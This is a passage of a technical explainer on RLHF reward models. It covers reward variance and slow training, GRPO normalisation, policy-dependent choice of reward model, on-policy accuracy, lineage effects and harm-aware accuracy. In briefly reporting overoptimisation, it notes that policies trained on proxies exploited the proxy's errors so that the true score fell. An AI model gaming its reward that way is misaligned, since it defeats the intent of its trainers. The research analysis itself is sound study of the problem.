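The slope for a response is small if the response is rare or its score is close to the average. In the example, the slope for A is 0.21 with the spread-out scores and 0.004 with the bunched ones. D's bunched score is far below average, but D is so rare that its slope is only −0.001. With the bunched scores, every slope is close to zero, so the objective is flat. If the spread-out scores are the true rewards, training on the bunched scores at first raises the true reward 57 times more slowly than training on the spread-out ones.

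The same reasoning applies to a full language model. Its gradient is the average over responses y of (r(y) − r̄) times a vector that points in the direction the parameters would move to make y more likely. For a given network and response length, the softmax function limits the length of these vectors, so the gradient's size cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the scores. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that uses the standard deviation to the power 2/3. That bound is looser when the standard deviation is small, but it still goes to zero as the standard deviation does. The paper also shows that the gradient vanishes in the same way at the start of each PPO iteration.

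Flat prompts were common in their 2023 experiments, which used two older language models, GPT-2 and T5, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of these, many prompts had a reward standard deviation near zero although the responses scored poorly, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses. The Adam optimiser didn't help, because it rescales the update for the whole batch and low-variance prompts still contribute little to it. Higher learning rates and more random sampling were also inadequate. Supervised training beforehand worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

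In those experiments, the scores were similar because the policy's responses were all about equally poor. The 2025 paper instead considers reward models that give similar scores to responses of different quality.

### Two theorems

Theorem 1 gives a minimum training time. For any target gain in expected reward,

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is for the starting policy. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by 10.

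A small initial gradient makes training slow only if it stays small. Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with it. This limits how far the parameters can move in a given time, and hence how much any expected reward can rise.

The constant C is too loose to predict real training times. Its denominator includes eight times the square of the maximum response length, which is about 2.1 million for responses of 512 tokens. The theorem is more useful for showing how the minimum time grows as variance falls, though it can understate that effect. In the example, the minimum times for the two reward models differ by a factor of about 6, while their initial speeds differ by a factor of 57. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound on expected improvement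 that grows linearly with a prompt's reward variance, but the improvement is in the score used for training, which may not be the true reward.

Theorem 2 compares two reward models used to train a tabular policy. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly, yet training with it can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. The second has an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, so with a million possible responses it ranks at most 0.0002% of pairs correctly. Training with it produces the same gain in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the policy's starting probability of giving some sufficiently good response.

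The proof constructs an accurate reward model whose scores are in the right order but all lie in an interval of width 1/T. Their variance is therefore at most 1/T², and a version of Theorem 1 for tabular policies gives a minimum training time proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The proof also constructs an inaccurate reward model that gives one good response a score of 1 and all others scores near zero, in the wrong order. Training quickly concentrates the policy on the good response, so the errors in ranking the others hardly matter.

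Both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The tabular policy in Theorem 2 is a stronger simplification, because raising the probability of one response does not make similar responses more likely. If the tokens of a 200-token response each typically have a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability p of about 10^(−60), and a training time proportional to 1/p would be impractically long. A language model can learn much faster because it generalises between similar responses.

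Multiplying all the scores by a large number would undo the squeeze in the proof, so that construction depends partly on scale. It would help less with the bunched scores above, because A and B would still be close together relative to D. Multiplying by 50 would turn D's score into −50, which would cause a very large update on the rare occasions when the policy wrote D. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that uniform scaling didn't change their results. They point out that scaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Adam probably also contributed to the lack of change, since it cancels most of the effect of scaling a whole batch equally.

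### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using RLOO. ArmoRM, the 19-quality reward model described earlier, served as the gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The proxies differed in the share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, that had on-policy training pairs, meaning that the starting policy had written both responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. The gold reward model labelled every pair.

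They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This kept the order of the responses for every prompt, but almost removed the gaps between their scores on that half. They then normalised all the reward models to the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
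|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The sixth reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six, the gain in gold score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of reward variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. An epoch here covers only half the training prompts, so these results come from very early in training. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the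 gold reward model, which had lower reward variance than any proxy.

With six reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on the sixth reward model, which the team designed to be perfectly accurate but slow. Flattening the rewards for half the prompts is much like removing those prompts from training, so its slowness is not surprising. Among the five proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so those five can't show which of the two helped.

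Four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave weaker results. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold score, and 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in the reward model's own score, compared with 0.98 for the latter in the main experiment. Variance therefore predicts fairly well how quickly a policy will raise the score it is training on, but less well whether the true reward will also rise.

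The proxies also lost their early lead as training continued. The gold score levelled off sooner with a proxy than with the gold reward model, and in some cases fell as the policy exploited the proxy's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The experiment supports choosing a high-variance proxy only when training will be short, as it often is in RLHF.

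### Does variance matter under GRPO?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which should remove differences in scale between prompts. In the four-response example, a group of one A, one B and one C gets advantages of 1, 0 and −1 under either reward model. The two reward models give different advantages only for groups that contain D, which are fewer than 1% of groups of eight. GRPO would also cancel the factor of 0.001 in the Pythia experiment, apart from a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The clearest example of a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly would then largely disappear.

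Razin and colleagues ran GRPO, but without that reward model. They trained three policies with about a billion parameters each against four public reward models. Their published results give correlations between reward variance and the gain in gold score of −0.82, −0.81 and −0.09 for the three policies under GRPO, and −0.56, 0.14 and 0.23 for the same combinations under RLOO. None of these figures is reliable, because each is based on only four reward models. The runs also seem to have used only two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the score gap, so the size of the gap cannot affect the update.

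Rescaling helps if small score gaps reflect real differences in quality, but it is a problem if they are mostly noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Rescaling gives the two groups almost the same advantages, although the second group's responses may be practically tied. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that every group has the same total squared advantage after rescaling, unless its scores are all identical. If seven of eight responses have equal scores and the eighth scores higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, however small the gap is.

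*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance, if everything else stays the same. With a hundredth of the variance, training would need about a hundred times as many samples to bring the minimum error back down. This result applies when the useful gaps between rewards shrink but the noise stays the same size, so it doesn't cover multiplying gold scores by 0.001, which shrinks both equally.

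Noise of this kind made training fail in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025). Sampling made the scores of equally good responses vary by about 0.00001, and GRPO enlarged these differences to the same scale as real ones when it divided by each group's standard deviation. The fix was to subtract the group's average without this division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) made the same change with a Bradley–Terry type of reward, and the policy's responses improved in both quality and diversity.

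Dividing by the standard deviation also has benefits. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that it acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on prompts where the scores vary little. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Removing the division lowered accuracy only from 30% to 29%, but it lowered the share of correctly formatted responses from 76% to 0%.

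Theorem 1 therefore matters much less under GRPO than under RLOO or PPO, because a uniformly small spread no longer slows training. The share of the spread that reflects real differences in quality matters more.

### Useful and spurious variance

The exact solution to the RLHF objective helps to separate the two. When the policy has moved only a little from its starting point, the solution implies that

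gain in the reward model's score ≈ variance of the score / β,

gain in true reward ≈ covariance of the score with the true reward / β.

The covariance is the correlation between the score and the true reward, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. A reward model therefore needs scores that are spread out and correlated with the true reward, which would explain why the average of variance and accuracy predicted the Pythia results best. The true rewards of the policy's responses to a prompt also have to differ, or there is nothing to gain on that prompt.

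Variance is useful to the extent that it contributes to this covariance. In the earlier example, where the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, suppose the policy answers red, green and indigo 30% of the time each and brown 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for brown.

| Scores | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown | Variance | Covariance with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
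| Arbitrary preferences | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.135 |
| Honest ties | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.135 |

Giving the correct answers the same score removes three-quarters of the reward variance without reducing the initial gain in true reward. If we divide each set of scores by its standard deviation, the tied scores give about twice the gain of the untied ones. GRPO does roughly this division when groups are large, so under GRPO, arbitrary preferences among correct answers slow learning. Low reward variance is therefore not a fault when it comes from scoring equally correct answers the same.

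High variance may not even indicate a useful signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses graders that mark answers 0 or 1 and sometimes make mistakes. If a grader tosses a coin, its marks have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for such marks, but the policy learns nothing from them. If a grader is wrong 20% of the time and every answer is correct, its marks still have a variance of 0.16, all of it caused by the grader's mistakes.

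The problem tends to grow as the policy improves. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a score as a response's true quality plus normally distributed noise. Suppose good responses score 1 point higher than bad ones on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then ranks a good response above a bad one 92% of the time. When half the policy's responses are good, noise accounts for half of the reward variance. When 95% are good, noise accounts for 84% of it, although neither the reward model nor its accuracy on such pairs has changed.

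For this reason, raising reward variance directly is risky. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores in each group to have the largest possible variance within a fixed range, while keeping their order and average. This always moves the top scores to the maximum and the bottom scores to the minimum, with at most one value in between. The paper reports that this makes GRPO training considerably more efficient. But for the bunched scores in the example, with a range from −1 to 1, the method would give A a score of 1, B −0.96, and C and D −1 each. The gap between A and B would grow from 0.01 to 1.96 and the gap between C and D would shrink from 1 to 0, although nothing in the order of the scores justifies either change.

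### Richer rewards on close comparisons

If a policy's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, a reward model that can express ties should give them scores with almost no variance. With RLOO, the policy would then learn little from the prompt, as it should, and developers could use the samples on other prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which enlarges any small differences, so the scores have to be exactly equal. Developers can make them equal by rounding to a few levels, or avoid the problem by not dividing. If the reward model outputs a distribution of scores, developers could also treat a gap as zero when it is small compared with the uncertainty about it.

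If a critique or a separate correctness score reveals an error that a single score missed in a subtle comparison, the reward gap between the responses should widen, and the extra variance is useful. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models with larger margins to increase variance, which makes sense for pairs that labellers can clearly tell apart.

Scoring several qualities separately raises another difficulty, because averaging the scores usually lowers the variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to score responses on five qualities, including completeness and communication. Within each group of responses, the weighted average had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the individual qualities the paper reports. Some of this loss may be harmless, since averaging cancels independent noise,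 but averaging can also hide a disagreement like the one over the warm and blunt replies. *GDPO* keeps more of the information in the separate scores by rescaling each reward within the group before adding them. In the tool-calling task, this raised accuracy from 30% to 33% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. However, those rewards had clear right answers. If the scores are noisy and the responses are nearly tied on one quality, rescaling would enlarge the noise in that score too.

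## Does the right reward model depend on the policy being trained?

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy generates, so the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and almost identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues build on this in Theorem 3 to show that a reward model that is better than another for one policy can be much worse than it for a different policy.

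### Two reward models and two kinds of policy

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof and has two good responses, a proof by induction and a geometric proof. One reward model gives the induction proof a score of 1 and every other response −1. Another gives the geometric proof a score of 1 and every other response −1. One policy writes the induction proof 10% of the time and the geometric proof once in a million attempts. A second policy has these probabilities reversed.

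If a policy writes the favoured response with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). For the first policy, the variance is 0.36 with the first reward model and 0.000004 with the second. Training with the first reward model soon makes the induction proof more common. With the second, almost every response scores −1, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The second policy soon improves with the second reward model but has almost nothing to learn from with the first.

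The theorem states this for two families of policies and a number T, which can be as large as we like. Policies in the first family write the first good response with at least some fixed probability, and the second good response with a probability of at most 1/T². With the first reward model, the time they need for a given gain in true reward stays below a limit that doesn't depend on T. With the second reward model, that time grows at least in proportion to T. The reverse holds for the second family. All the policies start with the same expected true reward.

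Pairwise accuracy can't show which of the two reward models suits which policy. Each reward model gives one response a high score and all the others the same lower score, so both rank almost no pairs correctly. Any ranking of the two reward models that ignores the policy will be wrong for one of the policy families.

Like Theorem 2, this result assumes a tabular policy. Real reward models don't give the same score to every response but one, and two language models seldom differ this sharply in what they write. The theorem shows that the best reward model can change with the policy, but not how often this happens.

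### Four public reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train six policies with each of four public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Two of the policies were "Instruct" models, which Meta had already post-trained. The team fine-tuned the other four on UltraFeedback. The table shows the gain in gold score, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the last row.

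| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
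| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The ranking of reward models changes most clearly between the two Llama policies with 1 billion parameters. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain for one and the smallest for the other, although both had the same pretraining. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for all three larger policies, though its lead for the last one is within the variation between runs.

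Choosing the wrong reward model made fairly little difference here. A developer who used GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for every policy, because it had the highest RewardBench score, would have got 95% of the best available gain on average and 84% in the worst case. The worst case was worse when the team repeated the three smaller experiments with GRPO. With Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced about half the gain of GRM-Gemma-2-2B (0.067 against 0.131), though it was still the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead, and all four reward models did about equally well.

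Reward variance explains only some of these changes. RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were equally accurate on Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, but RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the higher variance and gave the larger gain. With the Instruct version, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance and gave the larger gain. But with Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was slightly ahead on both variance and accuracy, yet its gain was about a fifth smaller than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and its gains in gold score were mostly small.

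### Lineage and prompts in PPO

Malik and colleagues found a larger effect when they ran PPO with 17 reward models. Their starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by supervised training of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A version trained with DPO, on preference data the team also used for many of its reward models, averaged 60.3.

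Nearly all the reward models that matched the policy worked well. Those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best policy beat it. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy had different lineages (the series of models each was developed from), or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in lineage did more harm. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly, even though that model has the same base model as the policy and differs only in its post-training. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data did badly with them.

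The benchmark gives no warning of this. These are the best RewardBench 2 scores for each combination of starting model and training data:

| Reward model built on | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Every score in the second row is higher than every score in the first, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring reward model would have picked one with the wrong lineage for this policy.

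The same reward models did well in best-of-16 sampling, where the responses came from the same Tulu policy, so they could rank what the policy wrote before PPO, at least on the prompts in that test. They may have misjudged responses that the policy only learned to write during PPO. The team scored the best checkpoint from each run, so a collapse late in training isn't enough to explain the gap. Alternatively, the mismatched reward models may have spread their scores differently and needed a different KL penalty. The team repeated those runs with the penalty about a third lower and still found the gap, but that is only one other setting.

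A different lineage doesn't always do this much harm. None of Razin and colleagues' four reward models was built on Pythia, yet all four raised the gold score of both Pythia policies. But those runs were short, covering each prompt only once, and the team first put all the rewards on the same scale. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so their experiment didn't cover more distant lineages.

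They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A developer would train a reward model from their own policy's lineage, include their own training prompts, and copy the high-scoring model's data mixture and settings. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a ready-made reward model.

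### Should accuracy be measured on the policy's own responses?

The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model should be tested with on-policy responses. Doing so seems natural because the model scores only those responses during training.

Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. In their Pythia experiment, described earlier, the share of prompts with on-policy training pairs ranged from 0% to 100%. They ran five versions, and the order of the gains in gold score after one epoch can be worked out from the rank correlations they report. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs came last in all five, behind even the one that ranked responses perfectly but had artificially low variance. The best reward model in each version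 had on-policy pairs for at least half the prompts.

Low variance could explain the last-place result in most of these versions, but not in the one where the team first fine-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback. There, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.69 to 0.76, and the one that came last had the second highest. Its accuracy on the policy's responses was 57%, compared with 63% to 70% for the other four. This is fairly good evidence that on-policy accuracy matters in its own right, though the ranking doesn't show how large the differences in results were.

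Wen and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing only the source of the test responses, while keeping the same ten reward models and Llama-3-8B policy. The table gives the Spearman correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality. This correlation varied by about 0.04 between sampled test sets.

| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
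| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The policy's own responses gave the highest correlation for PPO, but the margin was about as large as the usual variation in the figures. They gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n, which is more surprising because best-of-n selects from this kind of response.

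The source of the prompts mattered more under PPO. The team had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either rephrasing them or replacing them with new ones of the same kind. The correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share of rephrased prompts grew, while the correlation for best-of-n changed little. The drop is odd because rephrasing doesn't change the request. One explanation is that PPO exploits errors specific to the prompts it trains on, and a test with other wordings misses some of them. This also fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched prompts.

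*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* kept existing test responses but gave more weight to those the policy was more likely to write. Across four policies and 13 reward models, this weighting did not consistently improve predictions of which reward model would give the best policy. The paper concludes that improbable test responses are not a main reason why accuracy is such a poor predictor.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the weights were very mild. To avoid penalising long responses, the paper weighted each response by its average probability per token (a geometric mean). If two 200-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the policy is about 10¹⁹ times less likely to write the second, but its weight is only 20% lower. So if a test set contains only responses that the policy would never write, weighting does not change that.

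### How far the results conflict

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, mainly because the experiments varied different things. Razin and colleagues changed the reward models' training pairs. With fewer on-policy pairs, accuracy fell on the policy's responses but mostly rose on UltraFeedback responses. The two tests therefore ranked the five reward models in nearly opposite orders, so a developer's choice of test mattered a great deal.

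Wen and colleagues' ten reward models differed only in their share of randomly flipped labels. A reward model with many flipped labels will do badly whether the test responses come from Llama or Mistral, so the ten rank in much the same order whichever model wrote the responses. The result shows that the source of the responses matters little when reward models differ only in label noise. Public reward models also differ in their training data, which makes them more like the Pythia proxies.

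The responses also differed less in Wen and colleagues' study, where all four sources were language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and probably made many of the same kinds of mistake. In the main Pythia experiment, the policy was a small model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, while many of the UltraFeedback responses came from much stronger models. A reward model trained to compare good responses may have been trained on few examples of the mistakes that a small policy makes.

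The length of training matters too, because the policy's responses at the start are only some of those the reward model will have to score. The ranking of the Pythia gains comes from early in training, when the policy had probably changed little. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so their policy was free to move far from the responses in the test set. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors on responses the starting policy rarely writes have almost no effect on training, but the limit on how probable those responses can be shrinks exponentially with training time. A test on the starting policy's responses is therefore most useful for short runs.

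Developers choosing among reward models with different training data would benefit from testing them on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. This test can reveal that a reward model has only learned to judge other models' responses. It would probably not have revealed the lineage problem, because the reward models with the wrong lineage did well in best-of-16 sampling from the same policy.

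### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can keep a reward model matched to a changing policy by retraining it on comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Malik and colleagues cite Anthropic's early assistant in 2022 and Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 as projects that retrained reward models as the policy improved.

The Pythia results suggest that a refresh should add new pairs without discarding all the old ones. Using on-policy pairs for half the prompts, rather than none, raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback responses by less than half a point. Using only on-policy pairs raised accuracy on the policy's responses by another 2 points but lowered it on UltraFeedback responses by 13 points.

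These on-policy pairs were also hard comparisons. Even the reward model trained only on such pairs ranked 66% of them correctly, although the gold reward model had labelled them without noise. People would label such similar responses less consistently, so a refresh based on human labels would probably help less than these figures suggest. The pairs in each later refresh are likely to be harder to label, because the policy's responses grow more alike.

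A developer can check whether the reward model needs a refresh by pausing training, sampling a few hundred pairs from the current policy and having careful labellers compare them. With 500 pairs, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect a large drop since the start of training. If accuracy has fallen but labellers still agree, the reward model is probably missing real differences, and new comparisons should help. If labellers no longer agree, the pairs may be close or disputed, and retraining on forced choices between them would mostly add noise.

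## Which reward errors harm training, and which do not?

Pairwise accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but misrankings can have very different effects on the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues find that in policy-gradient training, some reward errors make almost no difference and others make the true reward rise faster.

### What makes a response more likely

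As shown earlier, training a tabular policy without a KL penalty changes the logit of a response y at the rate

push on y = probability of y × (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average score. The difference r(y) − r̄ is the response's advantage, so a response's logit rises only if it scores above average.

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average score. Suppose the average is 0 and two bad answers should score −0.5 and −0.9. If the reward model swaps them, its pairwise accuracy falls, but training still pushes both answers down. With exact gradients the average never falls, so a response that starts below average stays below it. The exception is an error that scores the best response below average, because training has to push that response up.

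Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are also harmless in short runs. Shang and colleagues prove this for exact gradients, which take every possible response into account, so rare sampling isn't the only reason. But their guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With rewards between −1 and 1 and feature vectors of length 1, it guarantees that the errors change the policy by at most 1 percentage point up to time 1 only if the misjudged responses start with a total probability below about one in 2 million. Up to time 2, the limit is about one in 50 billion.

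The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which can cause overoptimisation. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm by slowing training, even if the best response scores higher. The reverse error, a low score for a mediocre response, can speed up training. Both effects occur because policy gradient tends to settle on mediocre responses that the policy already writes often.

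### How a mediocre response stalls training

Suppose a policy has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward model that wrongly scores the 0.8 response as −1.

| Response | True reward | Starting probability | Push, true rewards | Push, mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
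| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.79 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the average score is −0.62. The best response has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one has 1.42, but the policy generates the mediocre one 20 times as often, so training reinforces it about 18 times as strongly. With the wrong score, the average falls to −0.98 and training reinforces only the best response.

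The difference grows as training continues. According to the equations, the best response reaches a probability of one half after about 35 units of time with the wrong score, and after roughly 10,000 with the true rewards. With the true rewards, its probability first rises to 1.3%, because the bad response is becoming less likely, and then falls to about 0.06%. By then the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre response, so the average score is close to 0.8, each update is tiny, and the best response recovers very slowly.

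Reward variance at the start of training does not predict this. It is 0.54 with the true rewards and 0.04 with the wrong score, so by that measure the policy should learn faster from the true rewards. The variance collapses later, once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues note the same reversal in their theorem, so starting variance is a less reliable guide than Razin and colleagues' results might suggest.

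According to the theorem, the delay can be arbitrarily long. For any time T, if the best response starts out rare enough, training on the true rewards takes at least T longer to come close to the best possible reward than training on a proxy that scores the mediocre response as bad. If p is the starting probability of the best response, the time needed with the true rewards grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) as p shrinks, while the time needed with the proxy grows at most as fast as 1/p.

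The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a linear softmax policy. In such a policy, each response has a fixed feature vector, and its logit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Training adjusts the weights. The main theorem also assumes that the feature vectors are orthonormal, so changing one response's logit leaves the others unchanged, as in a tabular policy.

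The theorem places strict conditions on the starting policy. With the rewards in the example, the bad responses must start with a total probability between 4% and 8%, and the best response with less than about one in a million, which leaves the mediocre one above 90%. The constants are also so loose that the two bounds guarantee a delay only when p is below about 10^(−77). The theorem shows that a long delay is possible, but simulations are better evidence that it happens under less extreme conditions. Shang and colleagues ran simulations with the same three reward levels, starting the mediocre response at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy lingered on the mediocre response in each case, and for longer when the best one started with a lower probability. The same happened when they estimated gradients from samples.

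A KL penalty, which the theory leaves out, can keep the policy near the mediocre response permanently. With β = 0.1, the exact solution for the true rewards gives the best response a probability of 27% and the mediocre one 73%, because the mediocre one starts out much more likely. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the best response gets nearly 100%, so the error changes the final policy as well as the training time.

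### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust the usual accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

r(worse response) < max{r(better response), r̄}.

The measure does not penalize a misranking when the worse response scores below the policy's average score, since training will push that response down anyway. The team estimated the average from ten sampled responses per prompt.

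They tested the measure by training four policies with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, using about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Their published results give these Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold score. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

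| Policy | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly did better for the two Llama policies. For the Qwen policy it made almost no difference, probably because an untuned base model writes such poor responses that few test responses score below its average. For OLMo it led to a slightly worse choice of reward model. The team got similar overall results with another dataset, another gold reward model and a GPT model as the judge. Still, the highest correlation in the main test was only 0.41, below the 0.56 or so that a Spearman correlation needs to be significant at the 5% level with 13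 reward models.

Neither measure predicted how badly InternLM2-1.8B would train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It ranked 83% of pairs correctly, and its harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85%, both near the middle of the 13 reward models. Yet it lowered the policy's gold score by 1.9 points, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.3 and 0.5. A GPT judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the untrained policy less than 1% of the time. The same reward model produced the largest gain for OLMo.

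The measure also counts some misrankings as correct when it shouldn't. If the reward model scores an excellent response slightly below a poor one, and both below the policy's average, the pair counts as correct, although training will push the excellent response down. A reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would get 100%. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that without the true rewards nobody can tell which misrankings are harmful, so the measure can only exclude some that probably aren't.

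### Partial credit

The stalling argument also applies to tasks that a program can check, where developers must decide whether to reward partly correct responses. Shang and colleagues added two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

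When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy in these settings learned both instructions in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions were about equally easy initially, both reward schemes tended to work. The team found similar patterns with a Llama policy and an OLMo policy.

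Once the policy always follows the easier instruction, partial credit gives scores of 0.5 and 1 where the all-or-nothing reward gives 0 and 1. GRPO rescales these scores, so the two rewards produce almost identical advantages. Partial credit must therefore harm training earlier, by favouring responses that follow only the easier instruction, until the policy seldom follows the harder one.

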